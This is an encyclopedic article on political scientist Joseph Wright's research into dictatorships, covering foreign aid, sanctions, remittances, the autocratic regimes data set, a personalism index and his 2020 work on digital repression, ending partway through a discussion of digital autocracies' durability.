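# Joseph Wright, political scientist of authoritarian regimes at Penn State

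## Training, the post at Penn State and research on foreign influence

Joseph Wright is a professor of political science at Pennsylvania State University who studies how dictatorships arise, survive and fall. He built a data set of autocratic regimes with Barbara Geddes and Erica Frantz that other scholars use, and the three drew on it for their book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). He also writes for general readers, and his Penn State page lists opinion pieces in the *Washington Post* and elsewhere. Much of his research examines how foreign actors affect dictatorships, intentionally or not.

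Wright first studied foreign aid. He held a dissertation fellowship in 2005–06 at the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, a University of California research institute, whose *Joseph Wright* page lists his topic as the effect of aid on growth and well-being in the developing world. He completed his PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2007, then took research posts at Princeton and Notre Dame. As a visiting fellow at Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute for International Studies in 2008–09, he studied when economic crisis leads to democratization. By 2010, when the Kellogg Institute announced his paper on sanctions with the political scientist Abel Escribà-Folch, he was an assistant professor at Penn State. He held the university's Hyde Early Career Professorship from 2012 to 2014, according to AidData's *Joseph Wright* page, which lists him as an associate professor. He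 became a full professor before his book on migration came out in 2022.

### Geddes on how dictatorships end

Wright's early papers take up a problem that Barbara Geddes, who taught at UCLA, set out in 1999. An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a government whose leaders did not win power, or no longer hold it, through reasonably fair competitive elections. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), Geddes defined a regime as the set of formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and policies. A regime usually outlasts any one leader. Brazil, for example, had several military presidents between 1964 and 1985 but one regime, because senior officers kept choosing the president throughout. A regime breaks down when the ruling group loses power, whether democracy or another dictatorship follows.

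Scholars of democratization had been generalizing from the region each knew best. Latin Americanists saw transitions begin with splits inside the government, while Africanists saw them begin with street protests. Geddes proposed that both were right about their own cases, because different kinds of dictatorship predominated in different places. She sorted regimes by who controls access to office. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who rules. In a single-party regime, a party decides, even if other parties compete in elections. In a personalist regime, one leader decides, who may be an officer or have founded a party but does not answer to the army or the party. She placed some regimes, such as Pinochet's in Chile, between these types.

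Her explanation is that most officers care more about a united army than about running the country. She modeled their choice as a game between a majority faction that prefers the barracks and a minority that would like to govern. If both stay in the barracks, the majority gets 5 points and the minority 4; if both intervene, the majority gets 4 and the minority 5. A minority that attempts a coup alone gets −20. The numbers are illustrative, but the large penalty for acting alone shows why officers try to enter or leave power together. When quarrels in a junta threaten to divide the army, most officers would rather return to the barracks, where they can usually continue their careers and draw their salaries.

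Party officials, unlike soldiers, have no barracks to return to if they lose power. In Geddes's game for single-party regimes, a rival faction gets 8 points when it shares office with the leader's faction and 3 when the leader shuts it out. It would get 5 in opposition after the party had fallen, so a faction that is shut out would be better off if the party fell, and the leader has good reason to include it. The leader's faction also does best by sharing, with 10 points against 9 for ruling alone. The stakes are harsher under a personalist ruler, where a faction that falls from favour may face poverty, prison or assassination, and the winners can gain by dividing the spoils among fewer people. Insiders therefore stay with the ruler for as long as he can pay them.

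Geddes checked these expectations against 163 regimes in 94 countries, leaving out monarchies and any regime that lasted less than three years. Her figures for the pure types differ widely:

| Type of regime | Average life of regimes that had ended | Share that fell in an average five-year period | Change in income per head in the year before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 35% | +0.4% |
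| Personalist | 15.1 years | 20% | −0.5% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years | 8% | about −4% |

One of Geddes's coding rules exaggerates the gap in duration between juntas and one-man rule. She classed a regime that changed character by its later period, so a junta that lasted long enough for one general to take it over counts as a long-lived personalist regime and is left out of the military average. The three-year minimum narrows the gap, because most of the brief regimes it excludes were military. Neither rule is likely to explain the party regimes' lead, which is too large.

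The article changed how people studied the subject. Panzano, in *Barbara Geddes, a Master of Comparative Politics*, counts more than 2,900 citations of it. The article was less useful on foreign influence. Geddes treated events abroad, such as the Soviet collapse, as shocks that hit some kinds of regime harder than others. Wright asked what happens when the shock is a deliberate policy.

### Where a ruler's money comes from

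In his early papers, Wright approached that question through revenue. In *Do authoritarian institutions constrain?* (2008), he looked at why a dictator would set up a legislature that could restrain him. A ruler who depends on domestic investment has to convince businesses that he won't seize what they build. A "binding" legislature makes that promise believable because it can hold him to it. A ruler who lives off oil or minerals needs investors less, and uses a nonbinding legislature to bribe and divide his opponents when they become a threat.

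Across 121 regimes between 1950 and 2002, Wright found that binding legislatures raised economic growth and domestic investment, while nonbinding ones lowered growth. The theory makes this hard to test, because if the two kinds of legislature arise in different kinds of economy, some of the difference in growth may come from oil and minerals.

Aid is also income that a ruler can get without persuading investors, but it can come with conditions. Donors had begun to promise more money to governments that democratized, and in *How foreign aid can foster democratization in authoritarian regimes* (2009) Wright worked out which rulers would accept. The offer attracts only leaders who expect to still be in office afterwards to spend the money. Its value to a ruler is roughly the extra aid multiplied by his chance of winning a fair election. A promise of $100 million is therefore worth about $80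 million to a ruler with an 80 percent chance of winning, but only about $5 million to one with a 5 percent chance, who would almost certainly lose power by accepting.

Wright expected dictators with large "distributional coalitions", those who spread the benefits of their rule widely, to have the favourable odds. As he expected, his data on 190 regimes in 101 countries from 1960 to 2002 showed that such dictators tended to respond to aid by democratizing, whereas aid helped those with the smallest coalitions stay in power.

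This democratization is limited. A ruler who opens the system because he expects to win may keep winning for a long time. In later work on Africa, Simone Dietrich and Wright noted that incumbents in established multiparty regimes left power after losing an election only eight times in the 20 years to 2008.

Other researchers have found aid less helpful. *The Amplification Effect*, a study of 124 countries between 1960 and 2009, concludes that aid strengthens democracy where it already exists and dictatorship where that exists. This and Wright's finding could both be true. If aid entrenches most dictators but encourages democratization under the few who could win an honest vote, an average over all dictatorships will show the first effect and hide the second. Sarah Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), using data for 1973–2010, found the negative link between aid and democratic change only during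 the Cold War. That fits Wright's reasoning fairly well, because a conditional offer works only if the donor would really withhold the money, and Cold War donors often wanted an ally more than a democracy.

### Sanctions and the personalist ruler

Sanctions take money away from a ruler, and their effect depends a good deal on which of Geddes's regime types he leads. A personalist ruler who loses a tenth of his revenue to a trade embargo has less to pay the officers, relatives and clients who keep him in power, and many of them have little other reason to be loyal. He could try to raise the money at home, but that takes tax collectors and a working administration, and personalist rulers tend to weaken any institution that might shelter a rival.

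The ruler could also pay fewer people. Those he kept would still get their rewards, but those he dropped would lose their income and might have reason to fear worse, and some of them may command troops.

A party government has more ways to cope with the same embargo. It can raise taxes, shift spending towards its supporters or the police, and ask its officials to wait for their rewards. Officials who receive less this year can still expect a career if the party stays in office, and every faction knows that it loses if the party falls.

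Geddes thought personalist regimes could withstand ordinary hard times, because a ruler can reward a small circle even in a badly run economy. The danger comes when he can no longer pay soldiers and public employees, so a mild sanction might have no effect on him.

Escribà-Folch and Wright tested the argument in "Dealing with Tyranny" (2010), using data on sanctions and rulers from 1960 to 1997. Sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power and had little effect on rulers in single-party and military regimes. Governments do not choose their targets at random, and may prefer to sanction rulers who already look weak. Escribà-Folch and Wright used a statistical model to correct for this, but the correction depends on how well the model accounts for why governments impose sanctions.

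The paper studies the survival of rulers rather than regimes, but the distinction matters less than usual for personalists. Only four of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's data survived for long after the dictator died or lost power. Geddes also found that 49 percent of transitions from personalist rule produced a new dictatorship, while only 16 percent of breakdowns produced a stable democracy. Sanctions therefore seem to work best against the rulers whose departure is least likely to lead to democracy.

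Escribà-Folch and Wright broadened this research in *Foreign Pressure and the Politics of Autocratic Survival* (2015), a book on how foreign policy tools destabilize dictatorships. It won the 2017 Stein Rokkan Prize for Comparative Social Science Research, according to Wright's biography in LLRX's *Author archives*. Wright has also studied human rights prosecutions, which make it more dangerous for a ruler to leave power, whereas an embargo makes it harder to stay. He has similarly remarked that leaders who expect punishment after a war have an incentive to prolong it.

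### Money from migrants

Most aid passes through governments or firms close to them, while remittances, the money that migrants send home, go largely to families. Wright had been thinking about migration at least since a working paper of May 2010 on economic crisis, openness and democratization, and he returned to it with Escribà-Folch and Covadonga Meseguer in *Migration and Democracy* (2022). They argue that remittances weaken dictatorships. Salcedo (2025), in *Migrant remittances*, a report of a talk Wright gave at UCLA, cites an expected $685 billion in remittances to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than foreign investment and official aid combined.

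The argument is that money from abroad can weaken autocratic ruling parties in two ways. Many autocracies hold elections, which the ruling party wins partly by buying votes, or by paying people to turn out, through local brokers who concentrate on the poor. A family with money from abroad has less need of what the broker offers, so turnout should fall, especially in swing districts, and the ruling party should lose votes that it used to buy. In opposition strongholds, the same money gives people who already dislike the government the means to protest, with less fear of losing a state job or benefit.

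Wright offered Mexico as an example of the first route. In 1999 Geddes still counted it as an uncertain case, because its ruling party had never given up the presidency. A year later the party lost an election and stepped down. His example of protest was Burkina Faso, where demonstrations forced out the long-time ruler Blaise Compaoré in 2014. Voters chose a civilian president in 2015, but soldiers overthrew him in January 2022.

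The political scientist Faisal Ahmed argued in 2012 that remittances help dictators rather than hurt them. In his account, when families use money from abroad to pay for services that the state would otherwise provide, the government can cut those services and spend the savings on patronage.

Wright and his co-authors took up this line of research in a 2017 version of *Remittances and protest in dictatorships*. In the 2018 article of the same title, Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright used surveys from eight nondemocratic African countries and found that people who received remittances were more likely to protest than those who did not.

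The survey is good evidence against the view that remittances only keep people quiet. It does not refute Ahmed's argument, because a government might save money on clinics while the recipients protest against it, and the survey cannot show which effect is larger. The book's evidence on that point is national. Wright reported a strong correlation between remittance inflows and transitions away from dictatorship.

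Families with a relative abroad may also differ from their neighbours in ways unrelated to money. They may have been critical of the government before anyone left, or may hear about life in a democracy from the relative. When asked about this at UCLA, Wright agreed that relatives might send home ideas as well as money, and said that the ideas were difficult to measure. He thought the money was enough to bring about political change on its own.

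## The data set of autocratic regimes and "How Dictatorships Work", 2009–2018

To find out whether sanctions or remittances bring down dictatorships, a researcher needs to know when each dictatorship fell. In the 2000s many researchers instead used the date when a leader lost office or the date when a country became a democracy, but both can mislead. The assassination of Anwar Sadat in 1981 ended his rule in Egypt but not the regime, because Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, succeeded him. The Shah of Iran's fall in 1979 ended a regime, but clerics replaced it with another dictatorship, so a study that counted only transitions to democracy would omit it.

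Wright, Geddes and Frantz set out to record the falls themselves. Their funding came from a competition that the National Science Foundation ran with the US Department of Defense, and the project lasted from September 2009 to August 2012. According to Penn State's summary of the award, *How Politics Inside Dictatorships Affects Regime Stability and International Conflict*, they planned to record about 60 traits for each of some 175 regimes. They also wanted to estimate how long each dictator could expect to last, since a ruler who fears an early fall has less reason to invest in growth and may act rashly abroad.

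Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) presented an expanded version of the list in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. It covers 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. For each regime that fell, it gives the exact date and means of its fall, the rough number of deaths and the kind of government that followed. The data set won the 2015 Lijphart/Przeworski/Verba Data Set Award, according to Frantz's *Autocratic Regime Data Set* page.

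### When a regime begins and ends

Under the coding rules, a dictatorship begins when someone takes power by any means other than a reasonably fair, competitive election or constitutional succession to an elected leader. It also begins when an elected government limits competition in later elections, for example by arresting opposition politicians. A country with competitive elections still counts as a dictatorship if the army bars a popular party or dictates important policies.

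A regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office. It also ends when a coup, uprising, war or invasion removes the government and a group with different rules replaces it. A regime can also end when insiders change the rules so much that leaders or major policies come from a different group.

Coups are the hardest cases to classify. When one general on a ruling council replaces another, the coders record only a change of leader, unless the new general's support comes from a different region or ethnic group, in which case they record a new regime. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz explain that they applied the same test to a peaceful succession in Cameroon. Ahmadou Ahidjo had governed with a coalition of many regions and ethnic groups. His successor, Paul Biya, came from the same government but soon concentrated power in his own small southern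 group, so they recorded a new regime from 1983.

How much political change Iran had depends on what one counts. Between 1925 and 2010, when the data end, it had three changes of ruler, one change of regime and no democratic period. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy, which his son inherited in 1941. After the revolution of 1979, clerics arrested most of the powerful figures still in the country and set up rules under which a senior cleric governs. Ali Khamenei succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini under those rules in 1989.

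### The size of the error

Geddes and colleagues compared their regime dates with two common substitutes, leaders' time in office and Polity scores. The average dictator lasted about seven years before being ousted, half as long as the average regime, so using leaders' tenure to measure regimes understates their survival. Using Polity, an index that scores countries from −10 to 10 by how democratic they are, can overstate it. If a dictatorship is counted as ending only when its score reaches the democratic range, the median one lasts 28 years, twice the 14 years in the new data.

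About 45 percent of leadership changes in dictatorships ended the regime, and fewer than half of those endings brought democracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

The errors also vary by type of regime. A personalist ruler and his regime usually fall together, so the date he lost office is a fair guide to when the regime ended. In military regimes, leaders lost power in roughly 16 to 20 percent of years, while the regimes fell in about 13 percent. Counting unbroken periods of autocracy works fairly well for monarchies and party regimes, but badly for military and personalist regimes. Half of the military and personalist regimes lasted eight years or less, and several could follow one another without a democracy in between. Bolivia had three such regimes between 1964 and 1979, all under men who were or had been officers.

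These differences can change a study's conclusion. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the book's data recorded the end of a dictatorship only if democracy followed. The data therefore supported only the conclusion that crises do not make democratization more likely, and a crisis might still have replaced one dictator with another.

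### Ghana, Botswana and the rule on elections

An election ends a dictatorship in these data only if the incumbent side loses. Ghana held multiparty elections in 1992, and many scholars date its democracy from then. Geddes and colleagues date it from 2000, when voters first removed the side that had ruled since Jerry Rawlings seized power. They reason that much manipulation happens before election day, when foreign observers may not see it, but a defeat is clear evidence that the government did not control the result. They call the rule conservative because it treats a dictatorship as continuing until they are sure it has ended.

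Botswana is a more awkward case because the data set treats it as a dictatorship from independence in 1966, although many scholars regard it as one of Africa's oldest democracies. The Botswana Democratic Party won every national election from independence until October 2024, when it lost heavily and President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded and handed power to the opposition leader, Duma Boko. If the data extended to 2024, the rule would end the dictatorship at that election but still classify the previous 58 years as dictatorship.

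The handover suggests that the party might have accepted an earlier defeat too, in which case Botswana had been a democracy for much of that time. It doesn't prove this, because a ruling party may become willing to lose only late in its rule. Mexico's ruling party also stepped down after losing in 2000, yet few scholars would call Mexico in the 1970s a democracy. The rule on endings applies only to countries already classified as dictatorships, so Botswana's classification also depends on a judgement about its government in 1966.

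Counting disputed cases like Botswana as party regimes raises the average recorded duration of such regimes. Researchers studying why party regimes last so long should check whether their results hold without those countries.

### What happens after the fall

The new data also made it possible to compare what became of dictators. Of personalist rulers who lost power, 69 percent faced exile, prison or death, against 37 percent in dominant-party regimes, the type that Geddes had earlier called single-party. For most types the risk is higher if the regime falls too, since the ruler's enemies rather than his former allies then decide what happens to him. It also depends on who takes over:

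| Type of regime that fell | Leader escaped punishment when a new dictatorship followed | Leader escaped punishment when democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Geddes and colleagues conclude that outsiders might push a party or military regime towards democracy by cutting aid, but would probably also have to offer a personalist ruler safe exile. Wright's work on sanctions found personalist rulers the most vulnerable to lost revenue, but they also have the most to fear from leaving power. The table does not show that democracy itself protects former dictators, because a ruler who negotiates his exit may secure both his safety and an election, while one whom rebels drive out may get neither.

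Democracy is less likely after personalist rule than after dominant-party rule. Between 1990 and 2010, it followed about 67 percent of dominant-party regime breakdowns and 50 percent of personalist ones. These are raw proportions, and Geddes and colleagues say they can't explain the difference. Personalist rule may damage the institutions democracy needs, or it may arise in countries where those institutions were already weak.

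How a regime falls may also affect whether democracy follows. Fewer than one in five regimes that ended through coups, uprisings, insurgency or invasion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. More than 80 percent of personalist regimes ended by force. But part of the gap in democratization comes from the coding rules. An election counts as ending a dictatorship only if it is competitive and the opposition wins and takes office, and a government that gains power that way normally counts as democratic. The gap would probably narrow if the comparison left out regimes that ended through elections.

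Geddes and colleagues used their figures to judge the prospects of the Arab Spring. They started from a 67 percent chance of democracy in Tunisia and Egypt, which they had classed as party regimes or hybrids, and 50 percent in Libya and Yemen, which they had classed as personalist. That would imply two or three democracies among the four. They expected the violence to lower the odds, and when they published in 2014 only Tunisia had democratized. Four countries are too few to test the percentages, but the forecast shows how much such estimates can depend on how a regime is classified. The rulers of Egypt and Tunisia had both taken much of the power for themselves, and Geddes and colleagues only narrowly classed the two regimes as party or hybrid rather than personalist.

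### Types that never change

Another weakness of the types is that each regime keeps one label for as long as it lasts, however much it changes. Matthew Wilson, then also at Penn State, argued against this in *A Discreet Critique of Discrete Regime Type Data* (2014), using an earlier version of the data that Wright had updated from Geddes's classification.

Wilson's best example is Brazil, which the data set classifies as a military regime throughout 1964–84, without recording the changes within that period. The generals abolished the existing parties, then in 1968 closed Congress, suspended the constitution and imposed censorship. In 1974 General Ernesto Geisel began to loosen control.

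That is defensible for Geddes's original purpose, because senior officers chose the president throughout. It becomes a problem when researchers use the label to stand for something else, such as how a government treats its opponents. Wilson reran a published analysis of civil war with three rival sets of regime types. Predictions from Wright's version correlated at only 0.595 with those from one of the others, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In Wright's version, military regimes differed from party regimes only after Wilson removed the five most influential observations. He argued that researchers should stop treating the three sets as interchangeable, but did not claim that any of them was best.

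Wright accepted much of the criticism. In a note for *Varieties of Authoritarianism*, a 2014 newsletter issue edited by Mark Hallerberg and Mark Kayser, he described three faults that Wilson and other scholars had discussed: a regime's label never changes, a cut-off turns differences of degree into differences of kind, and a label such as "party-based" doesn't show which facts led to it. One of his examples of research that used the types to stand for something narrower was his own 2009 paper on aid, which had used them to measure the breadth of a ruler's coalition.

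As an alternative, Wright took 25 variables that could change from year to year and used principal components analysis, which combines variables that move together into a few scales. One scale seemed to reflect the power of the ruling party and another the power of the army. In China, the party's score rose in 1976, when Mao died and his successor could no longer choose the party's top committee alone. It rose again in 1987, when civilians replaced some officers on that committee. The old classification shows one unchanging party regime. But the two scales captured only 42 percent of the variation in the variables, and neither directly measured the leader's power.

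### The group that seizes power

*How Dictatorships Work* is mainly about personal power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz wanted to explain why some dictators dominate their colleagues while others have to consult them, and looked for the answer in the period before the dictatorship began. They use the term "seizure group" for the small group that takes power, together with its organized support. After a coup, it includes the plotters and whatever part of the army backs them.

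New rulers have to make many decisions quickly, often with little idea of how they will govern, so they fall back on habit. Officers are used to a chain of command and usually make the highest-ranking officer dictator. A party that has fought elections knows how to bargain and win people over with jobs, but its local officials may change instructions for their own benefit.

The leader and his colleagues then bargain over how much say each will have. Colleagues can restrain him if they can credibly threaten to remove him. Officers can often make that threat because many of them command armed men. But they must also be able to promise that he will be safe if he consults them, which takes discipline. If junior officers might launch their own coup whatever the generals have agreed, the dictator gains little from keeping the generals happy.

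Turkey had a disciplined army in 1980. The high command planned the coup, the generals voted on it, and the service chiefs ruled through a council before organizing the return to civilian government. Zambia's ruling party was well organized among voters, but its leaders had little hold over President Kenneth Kaunda because they owed him their seats. He chose the members of the party's executive committee until 1967. The party then elected a committee, but it split along ethnic and regional lines, and Kaunda took back control.

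Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) report in *Military Rule* that about 60 percent of dictators who had seized power by force later created a civilian party or allied with an existing one. Regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one. Some of that gap exists because a general who falls within months has little time to found a party.

In a Danish review, Alexander Taaning Grundholm called the theory bold and innovative because it traces one-man rule to a regime's birth rather than to unusually power-hungry dictators. He expected the book to become a modern classic, but found some of its statistical analyses superficial and its assumptions about cause and effect "heroic". He also wrote that the book gives too little credit to Milan Svolik, who had already argued in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that a dictator shares power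 only while his allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

The complaint about cause is more serious. Studying groups before they take power avoids mistaking an effect of the dictatorship for a cause, since a party founded years earlier can't be a product of the dictatorship, but it doesn't rule out other mistakes. For example, a new and divided army may let a dictator take personal control, but the poverty or recent independence that left the army weak may also have weakened the courts, the civil service and everyone else who might have stopped him.

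### A yearly measure of personal power

To follow a dictator's power over time, Geddes, Wright and Frantz built an index of personalism with a score for each regime in each year. It combines eight yes-or-no indicators. Four concern the party and the government:

- The leader chooses the members of the party's executive committee.
- That committee only approves his decisions.
- He created a new party to support him.
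- Appointments to high office depend on loyalty to him.

The other four concern the armed forces and police:

- The leader personally controls the security services.
- He has created a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself.
- He promotes officers for loyalty or group membership.
- He imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial.

Personalism is a latent variable, which means that nobody can observe it directly and researchers have to estimate it from things they can observe. The simplest method would be to count the yes answers, but some of them reveal more than others. The index uses item response theory, which also underlies many school tests. A correct answer to a hard question tells an examiner more about a strong student than a correct answer to an easy one. In a common form of the model, the probability of a yes is

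P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the regime's level of personalism in that year, b is the level at which a yes and a no are equally likely, and a measures how sharply the indicator separates more personalist regimes from less personalist ones. If, for example, a were 2 and b were 1 for the creation of a private guard, a regime at level 0 would have a 12 percent chance of a yes, a regime at level 1 a 50 percent chance, and a regime at level 2 an 88 percent chance. Researchers know only the answers, so they use a computer to estimate the values of a, b and θ that best fit all of them.

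The index partly addresses Wilson's objection because it can show a general gathering power over several years while the regime's label stays the same. In a later paper, *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright estimated separate yearly scales for party dominance, military rule and personalism, and found that the personalism scale captured information missing from existing typologies. But none of the eight indicators concerns censorship or the legislature, so the closure of Brazil's Congress in 1968 would not by itself change the country's score.

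José Kaire raised a different objection in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (2022). The model assumes that each indicator means the same thing in every regime, although a ruling party may restrain a leader in one country and serve him in another. Using data on 204 autocracies, Kaire let the weight of each indicator vary between regimes. He also separated the power a dictator shares from the unity of the people he shares it with. In his formula, the elite's capacity to act equals shared power plus the product of shared power and unity. Even a united elite therefore can't act if the dictator shares no power, and rivals who distrust one another may fail to stop him even if he shares a good deal.

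That is close to the book's argument about undisciplined armies, but the index records what the leader has managed to do, such as purging officers or packing a committee, and doesn't measure unity directly. A score can therefore stay low while a divided elite is already too weak to resist him, and rise only after he has exploited that weakness.

Research on economic growth gives some reason to think that personalism is more than a product of one scoring method. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared growth in democracies, personalist autocracies and more institutionalized autocracies, using six measures of personalism and eight sets of national income figures. Not every combination showed autocracies growing more slowly than democracies, but where one did, the slower growth was concentrated in the personalist regimes.

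## "The Digital Dictators" and the evidence on digital repression, 2020

In 2020 Wright used the regime data to study, with Erica Frantz and the former intelligence analyst Andrea Kendall-Taylor, how dictators control protest in the age of the internet and artificial intelligence. They wrote an article for *Foreign Affairs* and an accompanying statistical working paper, but they claimed more in the article than they had found in the paper.

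### From coups to protests

By then the data set ran to 2017, and the added years showed that coups had become a less common way for dictatorships to fall and protests a more common one. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) counted 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third of them to coups and 16 percent to protests. Of the regimes that fell from 2001 to 2017, about 9 percent fell to coups and 23 percent to protests. Dictators had long guarded against their own officers, for example by overpaying the security services. Protests now seemed to be the greater threat, which raised the question of how dictators prevent them.

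The percentages overstate the rise of protest, which accounts for a larger share of collapses mainly because coups became rare. Protests brought down about 32 regimes (16 percent of 198) in the earlier 55-year period and ten between 2000 and 2017, or about 0.6 a year in both periods. Successful coups fell from more than one a year to about one every four years.

Kendall-Taylor had studied this change before Wright joined her. According to her CV filed with Congress (Kendall-Taylor 2019), she earned her doctorate at UCLA, as Wright did, and did fieldwork in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. She worked at the CIA from 2009 to 2015, then served as deputy national intelligence officer for Russia and Eurasia until 2018, when she moved to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

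In 2014 she and Frantz reported in Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* that the share of autocrats who lost office through revolt had risen from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. Those figures are for leaders, not regimes. In Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, they expected rulers to respond with tighter restrictions, such as laws against non-governmental organizations. Wright joined them for a 2016 *Foreign Affairs* article on one-man rule and for *The global rise of personalized politics* (2017).

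The three then worked with the political scientist Xu Xu on *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (2020), which used yearly personalism scores to show that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power. The personalism index already counts one form of repression, the jailing or killing of officers without a fair trial, so a sound test of this link has to leave that indicator out.

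### The argument in *Foreign Affairs*

*The Digital Dictators: How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (2020) opens with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In 1989 it had almost 100,000 employees and at least 500,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people. By one estimate, there was a spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could build anything similar. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one spy for every 5,090 people, and Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000.

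Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argue that software removes this limit. A government can buy the equipment abroad and teach a small group of officials to use it, instead of recruiting and training thousands of loyal agents to read messages and follow people. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen autocracies, and Israeli, Italian and American firms had also sold such tools.

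"The Digital Dictators" argues that digital technology can help a ruler in several ways. Better information about opponents lets the police target their arrests, avoiding the backlash that indiscriminate arrests might provoke. In Xinjiang, in western China, facial-recognition gates control which Uighurs may pass. AI can search huge numbers of posts and images for material to censor. A ruler can also monitor his own officials. China leaves many complaints about local corruption online because they show Beijing how its officials are performing. Linked databases let a government grant or refuse passports, jobs and school places based on a person's behavior.

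"The Digital Dictators" recommended that the United States limit exports of AI-enabled facial, voice and gait recognition and impose sanctions on firms and officials that take part in abuses. It also asked Congress to consider barring investment in companies that build AI for repression, such as China's SenseTime. It recommended that Washington help fragile democracies with laws and watchdogs to control surveillance, and work with allies on common standards.

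### Measuring digital repression

The evidence behind the article comes from a survey of country experts by the Digital Society Project, part of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large data project at the University of Gothenburg. For the working paper, Frantz and colleagues combined six of the experts' scores for each country and year:

- how far the government censors political posts on social media
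- how thoroughly it monitors political content there
- how often it shuts down social media
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks websites with political content
- how widely people use social media that the government controls

The index's six scores rise and fall together. Their Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, is 0.943. For six items on a common scale, alpha equals 6r / (1 + 5r), where r is the average correlation between pairs, so r is about 0.73.

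Such agreement does not prove that the scores are accurate, because an expert who thinks badly of a government may mark it down on every question. Frantz and colleagues compared the index with three outside measures of shutdowns and filtering and found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25. They point out that the outside counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts judge the whole country. The outside measures also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.24 for two counts of shutdowns.

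None of the index's six questions covers AI or facial recognition. A government can score highly by switching off the internet, which takes little skill, and Eritrea and Tajikistan both scored higher than their technical means would suggest. The statistics therefore cannot test the article's claims about AI, which rest on examples, mostly from China.

The index also combines tools that work in different ways, so a single score cannot show which of them reduces protest. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, argue that research on digital dictatorship should start from what a ruler needs: to know what people are doing, to influence their behaviour and to influence their beliefs. Monitoring serves the first need and censorship the third, while a shutdown stops people from communicating but also leaves the government with fewer messages to read.

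When Frantz and colleagues tested the effects of repression on protest and regime collapse, they held digital capacity constant, because the effects of a competent state might otherwise look like effects of repression. Digital capacity is a state's technical ability to filter, shut down or regulate online activity, whether or not it does so. They also compared each year's outcome with the previous year's repression. When protesters overthrew Tunisia's ruler in January 2011, censorship fell, and the experts gave the country a low repression score for that year. A comparison within the same year would make it look as if low repression had led to the protest.

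### Protest and violence

The protest analysis covers 88 regimes from 2001 to 2017 and counts anti-government protests of at least 50 people. Frantz and colleagues relied mainly on within-regime estimates, which compare each regime with itself over time. A dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of at least one such protest in a given year. A one-unit increase in digital repression, a little over a standard deviation, lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points.

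Nearly every method they tried gave a negative effect, but its size varied widely. A simple linear model gave 13 points, and a version that removed all constant differences between regimes gave 35. In that version, the result lost statistical significance when they controlled for trade or judicial independence. One likely reason for the instability is that most regimes changed little on the index, with less than a fifth of its variation occurring within regimes.

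The outcome also includes many small events, and a tool that prevents a rally of 60 people may do little against a crowd of 100,000. In the article, the three wrote that 60 percent of dictatorships had faced a protest since 2000, but that figure is close to the share of years with a protest. According to the paper's appendix, 94 percent of regimes faced at least one. Uprisings that might topple a government are much rarer. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) found them in fewer than 4 percent of the years that autocracies were in power.

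Cambodia is the main example in both publications. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands protested, and the government used force. It also had Facebook blocked for a time and closed internet cafés in one province. In late 2014 it created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and a 2015 law gave it wide powers over telecommunications firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the monitoring team or the law existed, so these measures cannot have started its decline, though they may have kept it from reviving.

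Digital repression might also replace violence by preventing protests that a ruler would otherwise crush, or it might encourage violence by telling the police whom to arrest. Frantz and colleagues found that yearly changes in digital repression and in high-intensity repression, meaning torture and political killings, rose together. An increase in digital repression also predicted more violence the following year, but an increase in violence did not predict more digital repression. The relationship had the same direction when they used measures of violence that draw on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, so the result does not depend only on V-Dem's experts.

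This contradicts the article's early suggestion that people who assume they are under surveillance change their behaviour, so the regime does not need to use force. But the violence could have another cause. The paper with Xu found that repression rises as a ruler gathers personal power, and such a ruler might tighten control online and offline at once. The tests of violence do not adjust for personalism.

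National scores also cannot show whether the violence was better targeted, so Frantz and colleagues turned to individual countries. In Egypt, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones, which helped it arrest at least 33 opposition figures. In Syria, the political scientist Anita Gohdes found more targeted violence where the government could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate violence where it could not.

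### Whether digital autocracies last longer

Wright and his two coauthors wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than earlier dictatorships and than contemporary ones that use less technology. They noted that a typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and nearly 25 since. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of technology, because many regimes in the later period, such as China's (1949) and Jordan's (1946), were already old when the internet arrived.

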